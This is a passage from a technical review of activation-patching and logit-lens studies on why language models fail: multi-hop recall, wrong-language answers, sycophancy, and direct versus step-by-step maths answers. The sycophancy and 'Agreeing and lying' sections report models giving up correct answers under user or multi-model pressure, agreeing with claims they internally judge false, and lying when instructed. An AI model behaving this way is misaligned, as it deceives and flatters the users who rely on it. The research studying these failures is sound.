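The control used a state from an unrelated question, but copied it only into the layer it came from. In Qwen2.5 3B, the control therefore had 36 attempts per question, while self-patching had 1,296. Accuracy was 11 percent without a patch, 18 percent with the control and 54 percent with self-patching. Some of the difference between self-patching and the control may come from the number of attempts.

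Two other results are better evidence that the entity's state matters. In a separate test on failed questions, patching the entity repaired 64 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for a random position. The researchers also patched the state from the simple question that the model had been trained on into the two-hop question, and largely the same pairs of layers worked as before.

The most effective patches all went into middle layers, but their states came from either an early or a late group of layers. The late group fits the idea that information arrives too late, but the early group does not, since moving a state from an early layer to a middle one gives the model less computation. Dai and colleagues conclude that the fact is present in both early and late layers, but not in a form that the middle layers can use. Alternatively, the early state may help by removing something unhelpful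 that the layers in between had added. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to states from deeper layers, so their explanation does not obviously cover the early group either.

Dai and colleagues also repeated the search throughout training, which showed when patches began to work. In the runs where Llama 3.1 8B eventually learned to answer the two-hop question, they checked the model when it had just memorized the individual facts. At that point, patching at least one pair of layers fully restored the answer in 73 percent of these runs, but the model could answer without a patch in only 12 percent. As training continued, more pairs worked until the model no longer needed a patch. In unsuccessful runs, the number of working pairs stopped growing before the model reached that point. The researchers suggest that once the model has memorized the facts, its training error is too small to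 change it much further.

They used this finding to design a new training objective. While the model learned the facts, they also trained the entity's state halfway through the network to resemble its state three quarters of the way through. Without any patching afterwards, this nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two Qwen models, from about 9 to 17 percent and from about 10 to 19 percent, and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models. As with Jan and colleagues, using a single pair of layers improved accuracy much less than searching over all pairs.

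This does not fully confirm their explanation. In a pilot test on the 3B Qwen model, training layer 18 to resemble layer 27 raised accuracy from 10 to 19 percent, but training it to resemble the earlier layer 11 also raised accuracy, to 16 percent. Making layers more alike may therefore help for reasons other than moving a fact from a late layer to a middle one. The choice of layers still matters, since training layer 18 to resemble layer 9 destroyed most of what the model had memorized.

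### The right answer in the wrong language

When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it gave the Chinese name for Toronto. In the middle layers, however, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English. The model seems to have retrieved the right answer but lost it while producing the Chinese word.

They studied this in Llama 2 and the smaller multilingual model BLOOM 560M, using 2,619 facts translated into 17 languages. They focused on facts the models got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in rank through the middle layers, as it did when the models answered correctly, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it in the last few layers. The researchers report average ranks and individual examples, but not the share of errors that followed this pattern. The average could look like this even if many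 questions failed earlier.

An experiment that replaced the last layers partly supports their explanation. Wang and colleagues used correctly answered questions to fit a linear function that maps an intermediate state directly to the final one. Using this function instead of the last layers raised average accuracy from 71 to 76 percent in Llama 2 and from 43 to 52 percent in BLOOM. Those layers therefore cause at least some errors, or fail to correct them, but most of the errors remained.

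Lu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on ten kinds of facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 21.3 percent correctly. In 21.7 percent of the errors, the logit lens ranked the correct English answer first around layer 21, but the model did not translate it correctly into the target language. In the other 78.3 percent, the correct English answer never ranked first.

This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who identified the final conversion as the main problem. The difference may come partly from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues looked at facts that the model could supply in English, while Lu and colleagues seem to have counted all errors, including those on facts that their model might not know in any language. Those errors would all fall into the 78.3 percent, even though the model never had the correct answer.

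Lu and colleagues tried to correct each type of error by adding a vector to the model's states. For conversion errors, they used the average difference between the last-token states of translation prompts and factual questions, and added it at layer 21. When the model had the right English answer midway, this raised the share of right final answers from 39.56 to 67.74 percent. The vector was the same for every fact and language, so it could not have supplied the individual answers. The later layers must have been able to produce many of the right words from information they already had.

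To study the earlier errors, they checked whether the relation reached the last token. At layer 16, the logit lens ranked a word for the relation first in 43 percent of English prompts and 33 percent of non-English prompts. They then averaged states from prompts that included five solved examples and added the resulting vector at layer 3. This brought the relation to the last token more often and increased the number of correct English answers. With both vectors, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points across the five languages. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked even better.

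Both papers rely mainly on the logit lens and on corrections applied to the model's states, not on patching activations from a successful question into a failing one. The logit lens can miss an answer that is present in another format, so some of the 78.3 percent may be conversion errors too. Adding a vector can show that a correction works, but not that the failing run lacked that particular signal. The translation vector, for example, might help only by making the model more likely to write in the target language. Lu and colleagues did run one activation patching check, which suggested that the English answer reaches the last token by about layer 17 and that feed-forward layers 22 to 27 convert it.

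### Transplanting a word without its language

Patching between prompts can separate an answer from the language it is in. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, did this with translation prompts, and Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, extended the work to more models. In one example, the donor prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. The recipient prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the donor's last-token state into the same layer of the recipient, and the answer depended on the layer:

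| Layer patched | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching in the donor's state between layers 12 and 16 changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The last token's state must therefore already encode the output language, while the meaning still comes from the recipient's prompt. The logit lens alone could not have shown this.

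They next patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its state at a given layer and all later ones. When the patching started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so this time the patch had changed the word but not the output language.

But the model might still store a separate version of "book" for each language. To test this, the researchers averaged the states for the same word from five translation prompts with different languages. The average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single donor did, whereas incompatible versions should have produced a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help in this way, so the benefit did not come just from averaging out noise. The researchers conclude that the model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. If so,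 when the logit lens shows "Ottawa", the model may hold a representation of the city that is merely closest to the English word.

These experiments used simple translation prompts that the model usually gets right, so they do not show where the model fails on factual questions. The order of the steps may also differ for factual recall. Dumas and colleagues say that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* found the opposite order, although that paper also reports layers where the last token holds the answer's language but not yet the answer.

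The same approach could test the Ottawa error directly, by copying the states at the word "Canada" from the successful English question into the failing Chinese one. If the results for translation carry over, the model should still answer in Chinese. If it then answered "Ottawa" in Chinese, that would suggest the failing run had not retrieved enough about Canada.

Another experiment would take the last-token state from the failing Chinese run, at a layer where the logit lens shows "Ottawa", and put it into a prompt asking for a Chinese translation. If the model wrote the Chinese name for Ottawa, the state contained enough information to produce the answer, and the original run failed to convert it into Chinese. States from a question about another country would be a useful control in both experiments.

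## Where does pressure from others displace a correct answer?

A model that correctly answers "helium" to a science question may switch to "hydrogen" if the user adds, "I believe the answer is (B)." Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with people who are wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in seven open models with multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When the user named a randomly chosen wrong option, the models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

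These failures suit activation patching because the two prompts differ only in whether they include the opinion, so the researcher knows what made the model fail. The researcher also chooses the wrong answer, so it is clear which two logits to compare. Both prompts can end in the same words, which makes it easy to match their last tokens.

### A patch in the last layer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to score the four answer options at each layer, from 0 (the lowest logit) to 1 (the highest). In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct option nor the one the user favored stood out. The runs with and without the user's opinion diverged from about layer 16, and by layer 19 the user's option was ahead. In Qwen2.5 7B, the turning point came around layer 22. When the prompt included the opinion, the correct option did not build a strong lead at any layer.

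They then patched in both directions. Copying a state from the plain run into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36 percent, and the reverse patch raised agreement in the plain run to 47 percent. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the output follows the donor run whatever caused the failure. The 47 percent is also about what copying a finished answer would produce, since Llama agreed in 46 to 49 percent of cases when users gave an opinion and described their level of expertise. The evidence for where the change happens therefore comes from the logit lens, not the patch.

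### Three models that agree on a wrong answer

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) patched many layers of Llama 3.1 8B and used pressure from other models instead of from a user. They chose 400 questions on history, government and philosophy that Llama answered correctly with a probability above 80 percent. One asks what Kant considered good without qualification, and the correct option is "a good will". The pressured prompt added arguments from three other models for the same wrong option, such as "right action", and a closing sentence saying that all three agreed.

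Llama switched to the wrong option on about 76 percent of the questions, judging by whether its state at layer 25 was closer to typical states for the wrong letter than to those for the right one. An audit found that roughly a sixth of the arguments accidentally supported the correct option. Excluding those questions raised the figure to 85 percent.

Pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Kumarappan and Mujoo then copied the plain run's last-token state into the pressured run, one layer at a time.

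| Layer patched | Rise in probability of the correct answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | None detectable | 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 | 97% |

They conclude that the pressure displaces the correct answer between layers 14 and 18. Copying only what attention adds at layer 14 raised the probability by 0.230, while copying only what the feed-forward part adds had no detectable effect at any layer in this range. That makes sense, since only attention can move information from the jury's text to the last token. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern at the same layers.

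A jury adds more than one element to the prompt, though, and an ordinary patch undoes them all together. When the three arguments appeared without names or the closing sentence, Llama switched answers on 36 percent of questions, compared with 44 percent for a single aggressive user. Adding a sentence stating that all three perspectives agreed raised the rate to 81 percent, so the claim of consensus had a larger effect than the arguments.

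Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched between two pressured prompts, using 50 questions. In one, all three models in a jury argued for the wrong option. In the other, one of them argued for the correct option, which was usually enough to keep Llama from switching. Copying states from the second prompt into the first at layers 14 to 18 raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.176 to 0.599. The reverse patch lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595. Since both prompts contain a jury, the patch did more than remove the jury's format. But the dissenter names the correct option, so the copied states may simply have conveyed which option the dissenter named.

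### Swapping the answer labels

The rise between layers 14 and 18 could have two explanations. The plain run's state may lack the jury's influence, so copying it removes that influence. Or the plain run may settle on its answer in these layers, so copying its state brings the answer along. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* separates these possibilities with a third prompt, which contains no opinion but swaps the labels of two options while leaving their text in place.

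| Prompt | Helium's label | Hydrogen's label | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D |
| With opinion | D | B | "(B)" | B |
| Swapped labels | B | D | None | B |

In both altered prompts, the model's answer changes from D to B, but only in the second row is B a mistake. The researchers patch the plain run's last-token state into each of the other two, one layer at a time, to see where the answer moves back towards D. The reasoning goes as follows:

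1. The prompt with swapped labels contains no opinion that a patch could remove. The patch can bring back D only by supplying the letter D. A state that stood for "helium" or "the fourth option" would not do it, because in this prompt both have the label B.
2. The layer where patches start to work in this prompt is therefore the layer where the plain run has its answer letter ready at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 17.
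3. In the prompt with the opinion, a patch can work in a second way. It can remove the opinion's influence, after which the model can pick out D from the options itself.
4. Here, patches start to work around layer 12. The plain run has no letter to supply before layer 17, so something else must explain the effect in layers 12 to 16, most likely the removal of the opinion.

The opinion thus seems to reach the last token several layers before the model selects an answer. The second step, answer retrieval, begins abruptly. In the prompt with swapped labels, the median restoration score stayed below 0.1 up to layer 16, then rose above 0.66 within two layers. Retrieval began at layer 18 in Mistral 7B and layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B.

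The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly after every swap of the labels and every swap of the options' text, to make sure it was not just repeating a memorised letter.

Step 4 has a gap, because the label swap alone cannot rule out that the plain run's state at layer 14 already represents helium but not yet the letter D. Such a state would have no effect when the labels are swapped, since helium is then B, but it would help in the prompt with the opinion, where helium is D.

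The comparison also helps interpret the jury results. Kumarappan and Mujoo's patch had closed 87 percent of the gap by layer 16, before Llama has an answer letter ready on the science questions. If the timing is similar for their questions, most of the repair came from removing the jury's influence, not from importing the answer. Running their prompts with swapped labels could test this.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

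The researchers then repeated both comparisons with the outputs of single attention heads. From layer 17 onwards, heads that mattered in one comparison also tended to matter in the other, with a correlation of 0.85. These are answer-retrieval heads, which have the same function whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. In earlier layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which the paper calls opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

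Probes support this division. Probes on the opinion heads' outputs could recover the user's option but not the correct one, while probes on the answer-retrieval heads' outputs could recover whichever option the model went on to choose. Probes also found that the opinion heads represented neither answer strongly during the plain run. Copying these heads' outputs from the plain run thus repairs many answers without supplying much information about the correct one, which largely resolves the gap in step 4 for these heads.

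A more direct test would take the opinion heads' outputs from a plain prompt about an unrelated question. If the patch works by removing the opinion, these outputs should restore D almost as well, even though the unrelated question has a different answer.

In Llama, copying the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads reduced agreement with the user from 100 to 13.5 percent, starting at 100 because the test used only questions on which the model had given in. Copying the outputs of ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6 percent in Mistral and 23.0 percent in Gemma. Switching off a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, but by no more than 16 in Mistral and 18 in Gemma, so the opinion is spread over more heads in those two models. A model that stops agreeing with the user may choose another wrong option, so a fall in agreement doesn't always mean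 that the model recovered the correct answer.

Opinion heads seem to carry mainly a reference to the answer the user prefers, which later heads can resolve only with the original prompt. The researchers tested this by copying head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Outputs of answer-retrieval heads made the donor's wrong answer much more likely in the recipient run, and outputs of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The reference does not depend on a shared letter or word. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, eight of the ten most effective early heads stayed the same.

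*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) gives a similar two-stage account, using persuasive passages instead of brief opinions. In Llama 3, the most effective component was a head in layer 17 that copies whichever option it attends to. Its output forms a separate cluster for each of the four options. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the correct option's cluster to the wrong option's, without gradually weakening. Heads in earlier layers read keywords in the passage and change a feature of the option tokens that determines which option the layer 17 head attends to.

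The same heads also respond to other misleading hints. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four kinds: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. The researchers chose eight heads per model and tested them almost entirely on errors not used to choose them. Copying those heads' outputs from the plain run reversed 69 to 92 percent of the errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with at most 8 percent for random heads. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

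These findings are strongest for multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues found that the heads they identified played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. Eight of the ten top opinion heads reappeared in the trivia experiments, which also have no answer options, but those experiments compare only the first token of the right and wrong answers.

### Agreeing and lying

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models can detect that a claim is false even when they agree with it. Pandey ranked the attention heads of 12 models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) by how much each head's output changed between correct and incorrect claims. This was done in two settings. In one, a user stated an answer and asked whether it was right. In the other, the model judged whether a statement was true. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the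 same in both settings, with a median of 67 percent. By chance, only about one head would overlap.

For seven models, Pandey also compared the top heads for agreement with those for instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert something false. The overlap ranged from 25 to 74 percent, and was 6 out of 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B.

These rankings measure how much a head's output changes, not how that change affects the model's answer. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, agreement and true-or-false judgments shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama 3.1 8B.

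In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the 13 shared heads raised agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that these heads signal that a claim is wrong, and that models agree despite this signal. In Qwen3 8B, however, switching off the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so the heads do not play the same role in every model. Qwen3 8B's true-or-false accuracy was 50 percent before and after, the same as guessing. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, patching the shared heads closed only about 13 percent of the gap between the two runs, although patching random heads had no comparable effect.

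These are not necessarily the opinion heads described above. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, one correct and one incorrect, so comparing them cancels out any signal that only encodes which answer the user wants.

The comparison with lying builds on *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), which prompted Llama 2 70B to lie about whether simple statements were true. This lowered its accuracy to about 2 percent. Copying the attention head outputs in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy to 63 percent. The researchers then used 50 statements about science to select 46 heads in those layers, or 0.9 percent of all heads in the model. Patching only these heads raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83 percent, so patching some of the other heads may have lowered accuracy. On five other topics,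 patching the same 46 heads brought accuracy to between 40 and 72 percent. The reverse patch, from a lying run into an honest one, lowered accuracy on the science statements from 96 to 20 percent.

Lying in this way requires the model to know the truth. If it had no idea whether a statement was true, it would be right about half the time, not 2 percent of the time. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. After that, many gave the opposite answer, as if the model had first judged the statement and then reversed its judgment.

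A model can agree with a user without working out which answer is right, for example by choosing option B because the user named it. Even a model that represents "hydrogen" as wrong may not have retrieved the correct answer, "helium". The overlap between heads is therefore weak evidence that a sycophantic run contains the correct answer.

### Do the layers disagree?

These studies report different layers, ranging from 12 to 32, for Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

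| What happens at this layer | Kind of pressure | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| A patch starts to remove the pressure | One user's opinion | About 12 |
| A patch starts to remove the pressure | Three models | 14 |
| A patch starts to supply the answer letter | None (swapped labels) | 17 |
| The wrong option pulls ahead in the logit lens | Three models | 17 |
| The wrong option is ahead in the logit lens | One user's opinion | 19 |
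| Output distributions differ most | One user's opinion | 32 |

The first two rows describe the pressure reaching the last token, and the next three describe the model choosing an answer. These five rows fit the same sequence. The last row marks where the outputs of the two runs differ most, which is well after the model has chosen.

The gap between layers 12 and 14 may not be real either. The experiment with one user measured logit differences, while the one with three models measured the probability of the correct answer, which a patch changes less when it is low. One study also kept only the questions on which the model gave in, while the other averaged over all 400.

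Averaging over questions where the model gave in and questions where it resisted can greatly shift the layer at which the wrong option appears to overtake the correct one. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested a single aggressive user, and the wrong option overtook the correct one at layer 27 on humanities questions but at layer 16 on calculation questions. The model gave in on 44 percent of the humanities questions and about 66 percent of the calculation questions, so the later layer for humanities could partly reflect the larger share of questions where the model resisted. Kumarappan and Mujoo themselves think the model can check a stored fact against the user's claim more easily than a result it has to calculate.

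### Does training teach models to give in?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People may prefer answers that agree with them. If RLHF were the only cause, models trained only to predict text should resist pressure better than models trained with RLHF.

Base models generally don't resist pressure from others. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their trained versions in four model families under three kinds of pressure, and the base model gave in at least as often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Gupta and colleagues found that most base models follow misleading hints in plain text. In chat format, base models can wrongly appear to resist because they rarely answer correctly in the first place and so have few correct answers to abandon.

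Training still changes how strongly the heads act. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, seven of the top ten opinion heads in the trained Llama were also among the top ten in its base model, but the trained model's top ten had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base. The top answer-retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both. Gupta and colleagues found that misleading hints had a stronger effect after a final round of reinforcement learning than before it in 12 of 13 tests.

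### Suppressed, replaced or never retrieved?

Wang and colleagues think an opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from forming. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe suppression. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, go further and argue that a critical late layer erases the correct answer. It matters which position in the prompt each claim is about.

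In the jury prompts, the question and its options come first, so the model's states at the options are identical in the plain and pressured runs. If those states encode that "a good will" is correct, the failing run still contains this information, and the model loses the answer later, when it retrieves the wrong option at the last token.

The repairs at layers 12 to 16 in the swapped-label experiment support the same conclusion. The donor had no answer letter to supply, so the model must have found the right letter using what remained of the failing run. When a user names a wrong option, "replaced" therefore describes the result, but "never retrieved" best describes what happens at the last token, where the correct answer does not first appear and then disappear.

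The evidence for suppression is weaker. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes on plain runs to predict the correct option. On the jury prompts, these probes were right only 18.75 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But in the plain runs, the correct option was also the one the model was about to choose, so the probes may have learned to predict the model's choice instead. If so, they would predict the wrong option when the model switched to it under pressure.

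The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features. At layer 19, they reset the 100 features that the jury had changed most to their average values in plain runs. The probability of the wrong option fell by 22 percentage points, but that of the correct option rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. Most of the effect came from features that the jury had weakened, so the researchers call it suppression. Copying the entire state at that depth closes about 97 percent of the gap, so most of what restores the correct answer must lie outside those 100 features. Many of the 100 respond to humanities text in general.

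Joswin and colleagues base their claim of erasure on the logit lens and probes, applied to medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying authority. But these methods would also read the correct answer less well if attention heads had fetched the wrong option instead. Showing erasure would require finding the correct answer at a position and then showing that it disappears from there. They add that an average vector did not undo the effect, but an average over questions with different answers is unlikely to supply the right one for each.

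The two groups also disagree about the effect of authority. Joswin and colleagues found that models gave in more to higher-status sources. In tests by Wang and colleagues, users' descriptions of themselves as beginners or experts changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points within any model.

Suppression is more plausible when the user expresses doubt without naming another answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" By then, the model has already written the correct answer in its first reply. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* copied head outputs from just before the first reply to just before the second. Only four of the ten most effective early heads in Llama matched those for a stated opinion. Several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer after the user's objection, yet replacing their outputs helped to restore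 that answer, which suggests that they had been suppressing it.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, using probes and steering instead of patching. The relevant heads in the middle layers attended unusually strongly to the words in which the user expressed doubt. When the researchers steered these heads' outputs away from the direction that predicted a reversal, Gemma 3 4B took back 34 percent of its correct answers instead of 41 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B took back 25 percent instead of 52 percent.

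## Can states from a step-by-step solution repair a direct answer?

A model can also fail because it has no chance to write out intermediate steps. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level maths word problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought), Llama solved 84.6 percent and Qwen 89.2 percent. When it asked for only the final number, they solved 8.7 and 19.8 percent.

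The reasoning run was the donor and the direct run was the recipient. The researchers replaced the state at the last token of the direct prompt with the state at one token of the written solution, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. At least one such patch worked for 99.5 percent of problems in Llama and 99.7 percent in Qwen, but these figures are weak evidence because each problem had thousands of attempts. The researchers conclude that single states from a written solution often contain enough information to solve the problem.

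This conclusion is ambiguous because a donor state might supply the answer, or it might switch the model from answering immediately to working through the problem. In the second case, the model would work out the solution from the question, which is still in the recipient's prompt.

### Which states work

The table shows how often a single patch led to the right answer.

| Origin of the donor state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
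|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the solution | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the solution | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and objects | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers entering a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

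These rates include problems that the model solves without a patch, so they should be compared with the first row. By that comparison, an early-layer patch in Qwen gained only about 5 percentage points on average, and patches from its calculations did worse than no patch.

The best donor states came from the beginning of the solution, and states taken at verbs worked better than states taken at the results of calculations. If the states worked by supplying the answer, the best donors should come from the end, where the model has computed the answer and is about to write it. Early states could supply the answer only if the model had computed it before writing out the steps.

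Probing studies suggest that a model's internal states usually do not contain the final answer before the model works through the steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from each point in a model's reasoning. On a task that asked whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the probes' accuracy stayed at about 50 percent until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to at least 94 percent. The probes found early hints of the answer mainly on questions about knowledge, not on those that needed several steps.

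Mehrafarin and colleagues also looked for the single best place to patch across all problems, where a place is one layer and one relative position in the solution. In Llama, the best place in the first quarter of the solution repaired 71 or 80 percent of problems, depending on how long the reply could be. No place in the other three quarters repaired more than 24 percent. This is much better evidence than the 99.5 percent, because it allows only one attempt per problem. But patching early states worked well only when the model could write a longer reply. When replies had to stay under 25 tokens, the last quarter repaired the most problems, and only when the researchers combined at least 50 places.

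### What the model writes after a patch

Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted the patched replies by form, which helps to separate the two readings. These are their results for Llama.

| Reply after the patch | Share, first quarter | Correct, first quarter | Share, last quarter | Correct, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written solution | 21.9% | 67.1% | 9.8% | 55.9% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 56.0% | 15.3% | 48.2% |
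| One short step | 8.6% | 40.0% | 5.9% | 32.7% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 9.1% | 48.6% | 15.3% |
| No usable answer | 17.1% | under 1% | 20.5% | under 1% |

Multiplying the shares by the success rates shows that most repairs came from replies that included some working. These made up about nine in ten correct replies when the donor states came from the first quarter of the solution, and about two in three when they came from the last quarter. Across the whole solution, only about a sixth of the correct replies gave the answer alone.

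Even the correct replies that gave only a final answer may have had little to do with the patch. In the first three quarters, 8 to 9 percent of the replies with only a final answer were correct, and Llama gets 8.7 percent right without a patch. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different mixtures of problems, but it gives no evidence that these states supplied an answer. In the last quarter, 15.3 percent were correct, which suggests that some late states did supply one.

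Late states may often carry the next number in the text, which need not be the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained probes on the state just before Llama 3.1 8B mentioned a wrong candidate on its way to the right one. The probes identified the candidate it was about to mention in 87 percent of cases and its eventual answer in 24 percent, where guessing would give 19 percent. But when Qwen3 8B reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Word problems are more like the puzzles than like these questions, since the model has to compute the answer.

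### The first word of the reply

Part of the switch into reasoning may depend only on the first word of the reply. A patch after the final layer can only change which token comes next, because no later layer uses that state. In Qwen, patching there had the highest success rate of any layer, 35.3 percent, so some donor states repaired the answer just by changing how the reply began.

Mehrafarin and colleagues print ten repaired replies from Llama that suggest the same thing. All five replies from patches at layer 13 or later open with the donor's word at that point, such as "find" or "splitting", while none of the five from earlier patches do.

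This could explain why verbs make better donors than numbers. A reply that opens with "find" has to continue as a sentence, and the model goes on to show its working, whereas a reply that opens with a number can stop there. Of the patches from numeric tokens, 69 to 81 percent produced only a final answer. A simple control would start the direct reply with the donor's word, without patching. If the model solved as many problems this way as with patching, the rest of the state would have added nothing.

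Mehrafarin and colleagues ran a random-vector control on about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems. In this control, they also turned the donor states only part of the way from their original direction. Fewer patches still worked as they turned the states further.

| Cosine similarity to the donor state | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
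| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 (random direction) | 20.7% |

The content of the state usually mattered, but the control doesn't show whether that content was an answer or a signal to start explaining.

### Changing the mode without supplying an answer

A donor from a different problem, like the "Queen" donor described earlier, could separate the two. Mehrafarin and colleagues always used the same problem for both runs. Other experiments have changed the mode without providing a solution to copy.

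In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a direct prompt and boosted one of these features once, at the start of the reply. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for a prompt that asked for reasoning. The average reply grew from 17 to 83 tokens. They boosted the same feature for every problem, so it could not have carried any of the answers.

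The two papers use different prompts, but 73 percent is close to what the best single patch achieved. Switching the mode is therefore enough to produce repairs on the scale that Mehrafarin and colleagues report.

This mode seems to involve more than writing at length. When He and colleagues asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next" but without calculating, the feature was less active than under a direct prompt. Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3 4B cut its accuracy with reasoning from 61.1 to 12.1 percent but left its replies just as long.

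Dura and colleagues measured only the token after "The answer is", so the model had no room to write steps. Different-problem donors still helped. Reasoning states can therefore also support a calculation the model does internally. Same-problem donors helped more, and the extra benefit might have come from the answer, the quantities in the question or an intermediate result.

### A direction for each question

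In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks: GSM8K, a set of true-or-false questions and 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle. They patched each token's state from the written solution into the direct run at three late layers. They labelled a state "recovering" if the reply matched the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17 percent of states were recovering in Llama and 28 percent in Qwen.

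States that recover the correct answer differ systematically from states that don't. Given one of each, a linear probe ranked the recovering state higher 84 percent of the time in Llama and 80 percent in Qwen. It did much better than control probes that could use only a state's position in the solution. Probes trained on one task also worked to some extent on most others.

For each question, the researchers then averaged its recovering states ($c^+$) and its failed states ($c^-$) and combined the two averages into a direction:

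$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

They turned the last state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, once and at one layer, without changing the state's length, and let the model answer. To test whether questions share a direction, they also used the average of $d$ over all the questions in a task.

| Accuracy | Llama, 25 tasks | Qwen, 25 tasks | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% | 9% | 20% |
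| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 86% | 83% |
| Average direction for the task | 46% | 50% | 32% | 44% |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% | 6% | 9% |

When each question had its own direction, the model did better on average than it did with step-by-step reasoning, and it used 19 tokens instead of about 200. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that written reasoning is not the shortest route to the answer.

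The comparison is unfair to written reasoning, however, because the directions depend on the correct answers. One puzzle asks whether Elanor tells the truth, and the answer is yes. States that make the direct run say "Yes" count as recovering, and those that make it say "No" as failed. The direction may therefore simply mean "say Yes", in which case the researchers supplied the knowledge of which answer is right. If the correct answer were no, the same states would have the opposite labels and the direction would be reversed.

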